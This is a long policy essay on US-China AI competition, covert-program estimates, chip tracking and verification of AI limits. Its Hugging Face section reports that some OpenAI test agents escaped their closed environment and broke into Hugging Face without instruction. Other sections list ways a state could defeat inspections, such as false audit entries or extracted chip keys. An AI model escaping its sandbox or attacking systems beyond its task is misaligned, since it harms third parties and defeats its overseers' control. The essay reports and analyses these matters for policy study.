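Anthropic's Claude became available on the Pentagon's classified networks in 2025. Anthropic's contract barred the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked the company to drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

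Chinese commentators enjoyed the dispute. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) describes several who concluded that an American company cannot resist its government for long once that government treats AI as a military asset. American officials have often said much the same about Chinese companies, and these commentators asked why anyone should trust an American system when Washington can force access to it.

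Researchers at Fudan argue in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic's two conditions mainly protect Americans and leave most military and intelligence work against foreigners unrestricted. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Yao and Li (2026), in *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report about the use of Claude in connection with the American raid on Venezuela's president. Both articles take their facts from the Western press, so they don't show what Chinese intelligence had found out for itself.

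Their colleague Jiang Tianjiao thought current language models were too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons, according to Yang (2026) in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*. He worried less about a strong American AI force than about battlefield mistakes and an arms race, and he wanted governments to agree on limits.

### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, a test of hacking skill. Some of them got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, leading American models refused to help because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

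Published Chinese reactions mostly treated the Hugging Face incident as an accident, though a suspicious government might have wondered whether the test was a cover for developing a weapon. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes a factual report in *Science and Technology Daily*, the Science Ministry's newspaper. The report noted that no human had told the agents to attack. State-led social media accounts promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model".

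Chinese media put more emphasis on GLM-5.2's part in the episode. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted experts in the *Global Times* who took the episode as support for China's policy of open models. The state news agency Xinhua said the model had "saved the day". ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used the model to investigate the attack afterward, although a Hugging Face manager said it had helped the company contain the attack quickly.

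These accounts present American companies as careless, a much milder accusation than planning an attack. Still, ChinaTalk calls Beijing's real level of concern about AI and cybersecurity "murky".

### Are calls for limits a way to keep a lead?

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States led China by 12 to 24 months and wrote most of the rules. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), published in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, criticized the policy paper for advising Washington to slow China down instead of talking to it.

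On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, accused Anthropic of overreach, surveillance and hegemony, but credited it with "astonishing technical capabilities". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking. The post described American proposals for control as "in essence" an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. Like Helberg's claim about a Chinese race to AGI, the post presented one possible motive as fact.

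Two weeks later, the *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal to slow AI development a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

Whether a limit would preserve the American lead depends on its design. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If both countries stopped training new models on the same day, the lead would last as long as the pause did. If they instead agreed on a ceiling at the current American level, China could reach it in about eight months at its present pace, and the lead would disappear. Amodei wanted to slow down only as far as the American lead allowed and to keep restricting China's access to chips, so the *Global Times* had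 reason to say his plan would hold China back. But someone who sincerely feared both uncontrolled AI and Chinese dominance would make the same proposal, so it is poor evidence that he is faking his concern about safety.

The Fudan researchers also suspected a commercial motive. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and on 4 June it published its call for a possible pause. The researchers wrote that such calls risk becoming tools of competition between states, a more careful claim than Yuyuan Tantian's. They quoted American critics of Anthropic, including David Sacks, who said the company used talk of risk to suppress cheaper rivals.

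### Suspicion of inspection

The Fudan researchers doubt that anyone could verify a pause because cheating would be too easy. They argue that a company could announce a slowdown and keep training in a private data center, and that the Pentagon's agreements with eight technology companies were moving more American work onto classified networks. They also reject Anthropic's comparison with the INF Treaty, because missiles changed slowly while AI models change within months. None of the officials and scholars discussed here claims that inspectors would spy on Chinese data centers or pick out targets for an attack.

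Chinese officials have come closer to the spying charge when discussing chips. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Researchers have suggested similar tracking to verify compliance with an AI agreement, so Beijing might regard such verification as surveillance.

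Chinese officials also have older reasons for distrust. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, and found none, but the United States refused to apologize. A few years later, in the negotiations for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, China wanted to make on-site inspections hard to approve because it feared that other states would abuse them. Under the final text, at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. China might raise the same objection to inspections of data centers, but that is a guess based on its past conduct.

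### The case for cooperation

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, thinks the two governments can work together on AI safety without trusting each other. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes starting with the risk of terrorists and criminals using AI, and naming emergency contacts in each government. She warns that if an AI system fails while distrust is high, the other side could mistake the failure for an attack. She criticizes Washington for expanding sanctions while asking for talks, and Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the talks.

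In May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising." Less than a month later, it published its suspicious account of Anthropic's pause. The two articles are compatible, since a scholar can distrust a company and still favor talks between governments. But Beijing also wanted good relations before Xi's September visit to Washington, and scholars at state universities may have written with that in mind.

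### What the published statements leave unknown

China has published nothing like a National Intelligence Estimate of American AI. Chen heads an intelligence service, but he wrote his articles for officials and the public, and he may have wanted to justify his ministry's work or repeat the Party's position. The Atlantic Council cautions that Chinese commentary on the Pentagon dispute was framed for audiences at home, where the authorities benefit from making American AI policy look chaotic. When several ministries and newspapers accuse Washington of "hegemony", they may be following one instruction, so outsiders should not count each statement as a separate judgment.

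Team B trusted Soviet statements meant for a domestic audience over those meant for foreigners. Anyone who read these texts the same way would accept Chen's warnings to Chinese readers and dismiss Xiao's case for cooperation, whatever either of them thought. Secret documents would help, but even those can overstate what a leader believes, as Andropov's speech launching Operation RYAN may have done.

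## Why are worst-case estimates of a rival's AI program hard to disprove?

An outsider can rarely prove that a state has no secret AI program. A search that finds nothing makes such a program less likely, but how much less depends on how likely the search was to find one. Anyone who assumes that the rival can hide everything will learn nothing from the search. AI programs also show fewer outward signs than missile programs did, although training the most capable models still takes many chips and a lot of electricity.

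### What outsiders can see

Satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, and radars and listening posts could track flight tests, which engineers could not hold indoors. Silos had few other uses, so analysts who counted them learned something about Soviet purposes as well as the size of the missile force.

| Stage | Missiles | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making the equipment | a few large factories | chips from a few suppliers, with sales records |
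| Testing | flights that sensors can track | tests inside a data center |
| Housing | silos and submarines | data centers that also do ordinary work |
| Result | weapons that satellites can often count | released models anyone can test, and unreleased ones |

The supply of chips is the most visible part of an AI program. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory those processors need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to focus on tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to train a single model across several sites, so no one building has to be very large.

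A count of a rival's data centers doesn't show how much computing power it has. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Some announced sites may never open, and a finished building may hold few chips. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that public lists of data centers also vary in accuracy and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

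Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps private. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but announced that it existed. A government laboratory could stay silent. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes one possible future in which a comparable Chinese model never leaves the laboratories and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumors.

Better algorithms are even harder to see, because a new training method requires no new building. They also change what the visible evidence means, since a number of chips too small to train a dangerous model last year may be enough this year.

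A chip's purpose is often unclear too, since the same processor can run a chatbot or help design a weapon. Procurement documents sometimes show the intended use. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research group, summarizes a *New York Times* report on documents showing that the Chinese military wanted Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games.

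Monitors could limit the uncertainty by accounting for the hours a data center's chips work, as Scher and Thiergart propose. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors can account for 90% of them, 720,000 remain unexplained, about a quarter of what DeepSeek said it used to train V3. But the owner has to let the monitors in. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would reveal what the chips were doing if a state was trying to deceive the monitors.

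### When a search finds nothing

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much an unsuccessful search should lower the estimated chance of a covert program. The numbers below are an illustration and do not describe any real country. Let p be the chance of a program before the search, and m the chance that the search would miss a program that exists. If the search never produces false alarms, the chance of a program after it finds nothing is

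pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 20% and a search finds nothing. If the search would miss a real program 30% of the time, the formula gives 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7%. If it would miss one 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%, which is barely below the original 20%.

| Chance of missing a real program | Starting from 20% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 55% |
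| 90% | 18% | 78% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% |

An official who started at 80% and accepts the result of the better search will still think a covert program more likely than not. More searches would bring the two officials' estimates closer together. Four searches of the better kind would reduce 80% to about 3%, while four of the weaker kind would reduce it only to 72%. These figures hold only if the searches are independent, since photographing the same roof four times provides little more evidence than photographing it once.

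Even a 7% chance of a hidden program may be too high for a treaty. In the earlier model of required detection, the agreement was worth 10 and undetected cheating caused a loss of 100 or 400. A 7% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 7, so the state could sign. A 7% chance of losing 400 is an expected loss of 28, so it should refuse. If a hidden program would do enough harm, an official can take full account of a reassuring search and still reject the agreement.

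### The error in the submarine argument

Team B suggested that the absence of any visible Soviet system for finding submarines might mean that Moscow had already deployed a hidden one. But finding such a system would have made American analysts more confident that one existed, so finding none should have made them less confident, if only slightly.

This follows from the arithmetic of probability. Let S mean that the Soviet Union has a working system. Before anyone looks, the probability of S is an average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

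P(S) = P(S | found) × P(found) + P(S | not found) × P(not found).

If finding signs of a system would raise the probability that it exists, finding none must lower it. This is because the starting probability is an average of the probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely that result is.

The error is tempting because finding no evidence does make a hidden system more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Soviet research has succeeded, and analysts would see a successful system half the time. The chance of a hidden system is then 25%. If analysts look and see nothing, they can rule out a visible system, and the chance of a hidden one rises to 33%. But the chance of any working system, which is what mattered for the safety of American submarines, falls from 50% to 33%.

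Team B had a reason to distrust the search. It argued that American intelligence had a good deal of information about Soviet research but a limited ability to understand it. That argument supports a high m, which would make the fall in probability very small but could not turn it into a rise.

### Assuming perfect concealment

If m is 100%, meaning concealment is perfect, the formula returns the starting probability no matter how many searches find nothing. An analyst who assumes perfect concealment can therefore keep the same estimate indefinitely without misreporting any facts.

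A recent suspicion about China comes close to this. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that a Chinese military site, which he thinks is probably a hardened command center, may also hide data centers for building AGI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a government committed to such a program would try to conceal it. That is true, and because he describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist, its failure to find evidence should change an estimate very little. But an attempt at concealment might fail, and the missing evidence does not support his suspicion.

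People can reasonably be unsure how good a rival's concealment is. Suppose the 20% chance of a program is split equally between a program that each search has a 30% chance of missing and one that no search can find. Repeated independent searches that found nothing would lower the total probability of a program toward 11%, but never below it. That remaining 11% rests entirely on the possibility of perfect concealment. An analyst who relies on it should have to explain how the state could hide so many chips and so much electricity, and keep so many people quiet.

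Cheaters have to escape every method of detection, every time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on AI verification, argues that this favors the monitors. It uses a model from cryptography in which a state decides not to cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Adding independent methods raises the chance of detection, even if each is unreliable.

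Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people for detection: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They say the effectiveness of all three is unclear. For example, how well a whistleblower program works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

How long a secret lasts depends heavily on the loyalty of the people who know it. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden data center, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in any year. The secret has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of lasting a year, and will more likely than not be exposed within about four months. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, those figures rise to 82% and about three and a half years. Fear and careful selection can reduce each person's chance further. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely secret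 for years despite its huge staff.

### How many chips could a state hide?

Chip counts limit the worst case. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming owners, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, which one state could reach only by controlling nearly all of those chips.

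AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the scenario, the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million unaccounted for. This estimate assumes that both governments cooperate and that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC supply customer records. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure of about 99% for the share of computing power in large data centers that states could declare, but they are describing the same plan, so their figure is not independent support.

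Import counts are much less certain because smugglers do not report their sales. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. A smuggled chip also does not necessarily belong to a secret state program, since Chinese companies want chips for ordinary commercial work too.

Satellites can find large data centers from their buildings and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single test of a program that looks for data centers in images. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Their figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap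 and Barten think nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

Electricity use is another clue. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are that large, few enough for inspectors to work through. The same source estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers are above a tenth of a megawatt, but ordinary businesses also use that much power. Monitoring electricity use requires cooperation from the utilities that hold the records, whereas a state can use its own satellites without asking. IFP, an American policy organization, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help.

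Whether a hidden site of a given size matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements whose strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each hidden chip ran at about 330 trillion operations per second, the speed implied by DeepSeek's reported figures, reaching two of these limits would take the following times.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
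|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about a year | 96 years |
| 10,000 | 5 weeks | almost 10 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 days | about a year |
| 1,000,000 | 8 hours | 5 weeks |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break the lower limit in just over a month, but could not realistically break the higher one. These estimates assume the chips work together efficiently, which is harder if they are spread across many sites.

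A hidden program's size relative to open ones also matters. Rodriguez and Cox report the AI Futures Project's view that a covert program using smuggled chips could not keep up with the programs that states declare. That is plausible if progress depends mainly on computing power. A worst-case estimate should therefore include how many chips the rival would need and where they might have come from. Others can then compare the estimate with production figures, and may find that it requires more chips than anyone could have diverted.

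### Reassuring estimates are hard to disprove too

A claim that a rival has no covert program can also be hard to refute, even though one discovery should be enough. A person who trusts the rival can explain a newly found data center as a commercial one, just as Soviet officials explained the Krasnoyarsk radar as a satellite-tracking station. Someone can also make the opposite mistake about m by assuming that a search would have found any program. The formula then gives a probability of zero after one failed search, and the Soviet biological weapons program shows that this result can be badly wrong.

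Reassuring estimates of Chinese AI have been wrong before. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's progress in early 2025 surprised many American security officials and researchers. Even a well-measured eight-month lag between released models does not rule out a better model in a government laboratory, and outsiders cannot check whether one exists.

Improvements in algorithms could make even a correct count of chips a poor guide to what a rival's AI can do. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers will probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so controls on large data centers would not be enough. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Neither gave evidence that would settle the matter. If the first commenter is right, a few thousand hidden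 chips might be as dangerous as a million are now.

Slower progress could have a similar effect within a few years. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. After two years, the same model would take about 11,000 chips, close to the smallest site that satellites reliably find. After three years, it would take about 3,700, well below that. If inspectors correctly reported this year that a state had no hidden site big enough to train the model, their finding could be wrong by the third year, even if the state acquired no new chips.

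## What would the same pattern look like in negotiations over AI limits?

In early December 2026 the United States and China had no agreement to limit AI, so neither could accuse the other of breaking one. They had agreed only to discuss the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Researchers' proposals for verifying limits were much more detailed than the diplomats' discussions of the limits themselves.

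### The talks so far

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led talks on AI in New York in September, alongside trade negotiations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called these talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. Later that month the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two sides confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether they met that day.

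After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account said AI should stay under human control but did not mention military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out.

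TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but can't show whether an officer decided to launch or merely followed a computer's instruction. The governments also haven't defined what counts as a "major" operation.

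On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Ten days earlier, Bessent had said the two sides would share their methods of testing models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. He made no commitment to restrict AI development, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*.

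Even the incident channel raises a question about estimates, because somebody has to decide which threats are serious. Huxiu's *中美AI具體谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, says the two sides have not settled whether one government alone can define a serious threat. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents. He thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

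The columnist at Huxiu connects the channel with a CNN report published two days before the September talks. According to CNN, American military analysts had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has said the incident led to the channel, and the dates alone are weak evidence. But it resembles the *Yinhe* search of 1993 and shows that AI can also produce a false estimate of a rival.

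### What people say about cheating and restraint

American officials have said more in public about Chinese misconduct than about how to verify a limit. They accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An opponent of an arms agreement could cite these accusations as a record of bad faith, even though they do not concern such an agreement. But a company's breach of another company's terms of use is weak evidence of whether its government would keep a promise to Washington.

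Some members of Congress have treated competition with China as a reason not to regulate American companies. Baker and colleagues quote a senior legislator who feared that with overly aggressive rules "we'll wind up ceding ground to China". They also quote a similar Chinese argument that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. But in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In her post, as VOA quotes it, she does not say how Americans would know whether China had stopped too.

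Dario Amodei's September proposal to slow down only as far as the American lead allowed would not need Chinese consent, but it would need a continuing estimate of that lead that accounts for any Chinese models nobody outside China has seen. An official who assumed that China had a strong secret model would conclude that the United States had no lead and so could not slow down under the proposal.

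Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published further calls for caution on 30 November. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a general slowdown that week, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, wanted to restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Both proposals are narrower than a cap on training, but not necessarily easier to verify. Monitors can check a cap by accounting for chips, but they would have to examine the model to check Gao's rule.

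### What monitors could check

Baker and colleagues describe many of the same methods as Scher and Thiergart. The table summarizes what each method could show and what the inspected state would give away.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | declared chips are present and stay there | usable now | the site's location, size and layout |
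| Location checks by the chips | roughly where each chip is | needs chips that resist tampering | a general location |
| Compute accounting | the chips did the declared work | needs research and trusted computers | models, data and code, unless protected |
| Devices on network cables | traffic between chips fits the declared work | needs development | data that may include the model |
| Security features inside chips | which programs a chip ran | serious unsolved security problems | potentially everything the chip does |
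| Whistleblowers and interviews | almost any violation | usable soon | whatever the staff know |
| National intelligence | almost any violation | needs no agreement | whatever the other side can collect |

A location check works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip is at most

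ct/2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. A reply within four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers. The chip can delay its answer and seem farther away, but it cannot seem nearer. The weak point is the key. If a state extracts it, another device can answer while the chip works somewhere else.

Compute accounting resembles a financial audit. The operator records what its chips did. Monitors then choose parts of the record at random and repeat those calculations on separate computers that both governments trust. They also use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips could have done, so the operator cannot simply leave a training run out of the record.

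Suppose a state disguises a forbidden training run with k false entries, and monitors repeat a share s of all the entries. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If monitors repeat the computations behind 1% of the entries, they have a 95% chance of catching a violation that needed 300 false entries, but only an 18% chance if it needed 20. A state could also design code and data to pass these checks, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The trusted computers do not exist yet.

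Devices on the cables between chips could check for traffic that does not fit the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centers. A related design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

They also favor a simpler method that requires no access to code, which is to limit the traffic in and out of groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users send out only text. A limit on a group of 128 chips, for example, could keep it from taking part in a large training run but still let it serve users. Monitors would have to make sure nobody removed the limit, but would not need to see the model.

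An agreement on model safety would also require tests. Some chips have a protected area that could run only code both governments had approved, without revealing either side's secrets. Monitors could use it to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could keep out a government's hackers, and they think the science of testing models is too young to establish many of the properties that matter.

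Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and are more hopeful about them than Baker and colleagues. Both groups think most of the technical methods are not ready, but Scher and Thiergart think governments could still verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. An early agreement would therefore depend on the more intrusive methods.

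### When inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that intrusive inspection is the main obstacle to agreements. A state must show enough of its forces to convince the other side that it is complying, but the same information may help the other side attack it or gain some other military advantage. If reassuring the other side requires showing more than is safe, the two states cannot make a deal, even if both would save money and neither plans to cheat.

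Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. The Iraqi case shows that a host's fear can be justified. The *Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. SALT avoided much of the problem because satellites had already photographed the silos, so the agreements revealed little more.

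Write A for the amount of access that would reassure the inspecting state and S for the most that the host can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

A ≤ S.

Worst-case estimates on either side can prevent this. If Washington assumes that China will cheat cleverly, A goes up. If Beijing assumes that American inspectors will spy or choose targets, S goes down. Each government may then take the other's position as confirmation of its own assumption. Baker and colleagues note that monitors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as monitors do in nuclear nonproliferation. But a compliant state that fears espionage would also refuse, so refusal is weaker evidence of cheating when the inspection is very intrusive.

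AI makes some of these risks worse because an inspector who copied a model's trained parameters would have the model itself, which could not happen with a missile. Better technology could also reduce the risk in a way that was difficult with missiles. If a sealed device reports only whether the traffic is within the agreed limit, A may need very little access. Both governments would still have to trust the device, and Beijing already suspects that American chips contain backdoors.

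### How demands could grow

Neither government has publicly proposed inspecting the other's AI data centers, so the rest of this sequence is a projection. Suppose they agree in principle to cap training at 10²⁶ operations per model and to inspect declared data centers with at least 10,000 advanced chips. Suppose also that some American officials believe China will break any agreement it can.

They would first demand access to any suspicious building, in case it held a data center that China had not declared. The concern is reasonable, and it also applies to declared sites with fewer than 10,000 chips. At the speed implied by DeepSeek's reported figures, 5,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, well below the cap. Twenty such sites working together could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶, enough to exceed the cap even if slow connections between them cost some efficiency. Scher and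 Thiergart accept that monitors might have to watch relatively small sites for this reason.

The next demand could be to monitor all computing, not only large training runs. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, or get better answers by letting it calculate for longer. A cap on the original training run would miss these gains. To catch them, monitors would need to examine the chips that serve ordinary customers, including banks and hospitals. Baker and colleagues would exempt most smaller users, but an official who assumes that any small job could be part of a secret program would want to monitor them too.

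Finally, the officials could ask for near-certain detection of every violation instead of timely detection of large ones. Under the audit formula, monitors would have to repeat about 21% of the work, instead of 1%, to have a 99% chance of catching a violation with 20 false entries. They would have to repeat 99% to have the same chance of catching a single false entry. The trusted computers would then need to be nearly as large as the data centers they checked, and almost every declared calculation would pass through them.

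Chinese officials could make similar demands, pointing out that American companies do AI work on classified Pentagon networks and insisting on seeing those too. Washington would probably refuse, as it backed away from "anywhere, anytime" inspections in 1987 when it considered what Soviet inspectors might see. American companies also own many more advanced chips than Chinese companies do, so equal rules would expose more American sites. Each demand would have a technical justification, so observers could not infer the motive from the demand alone.

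### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Team B's conclusions and the CPD's pamphlets affected a debate about particular missiles and limits, but there is no AI treaty text for opponents to attack. A worst-case estimate of Chinese AI could matter much earlier, by persuading a president not to propose limits. The Senate's two-thirds rule might not matter, because presidents can make some international agreements without submitting them as treaties. Such an agreement would be easier to conclude, but the next president could also abandon it more easily.

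Private companies also have a larger role in AI. Governments owned the missiles they negotiated over, although the INF Treaty required access to some contractors' plants. Companies own most of the leading AI models and data centers, and have trade secrets to protect from each other as well as from foreign governments. They also produce many of the estimates of Chinese progress, often with a commercial interest in the result. On the other hand, commercial programs leave sales records, and their employees can leave for a competitor, which Soviet missile designers could not do.

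Of the differences between missiles and AI, civilian use is the hardest for negotiators to deal with. A complete ban made the INF Treaty easier to verify, but no government wants to ban all AI, so a country could always disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

Civilian nuclear energy is a better comparison for AI limits than missiles are. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects power plants and fuel factories to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and aims to detect the loss of that much unused plutonium within about a month. Negotiators could set a similar threshold for chips. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given model requires, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year.

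The IAEA's history also shows that a demand to look beyond declared sites can be a sensible response to cheating. In 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while the agency was inspecting its declared material. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared places. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but most of them had no nuclear weapons to hide, and the United States accepted it only with a national security exemption.

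The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with private industry in a similar way. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may cover equipment and limit access to protect secrets. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on security grounds. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so the convention shows that rivals will accept this right on paper, but not how they would behave if someone used it.

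### If a small hidden program could be decisive

People who want very strict verification can also argue that a little cheating is more dangerous with AI than with missiles. Harold Brown's defense of SALT II relied on arsenals so large that a little cheating could not upset the balance. A small AI program might matter much more if it produced a system that could improve itself. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong forum, said that such self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber.

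In the earlier model, a government that estimated a 20% chance of cheating, a loss of 100 and a benefit of 10 needed a detection rate of 50%. If hidden AI could bring a decisive advantage, the loss might be 10,000. The required detection rate would then rise to 99.5%, even if the government still put the chance of cheating at 20%.

A freeze would also make a small hidden program more dangerous, because the largest legal program would stop growing. Suppose the hidden program starts with a tenth of the legal program's effective computing power (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) and doubles that power every six months. It never catches up if the legal program grows at the same rate, but it passes the legal program in about 20 months if the legal program is frozen.

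Those who would accept less than certainty can answer that a race without an agreement carries the same danger. If the rival could gain a decisive advantage by working openly, an agreement that prevents this has a large benefit. Raising the benefit in the example from 10 to 1,000 lowers the required detection rate from 99.5% back to 50%. They can also point out that if monitors have an independent 15% chance each month of finding the hidden program, they have a 96% chance of finding it within the 20 months. The other state could then resume its own work, if it had kept its chips and staff ready.

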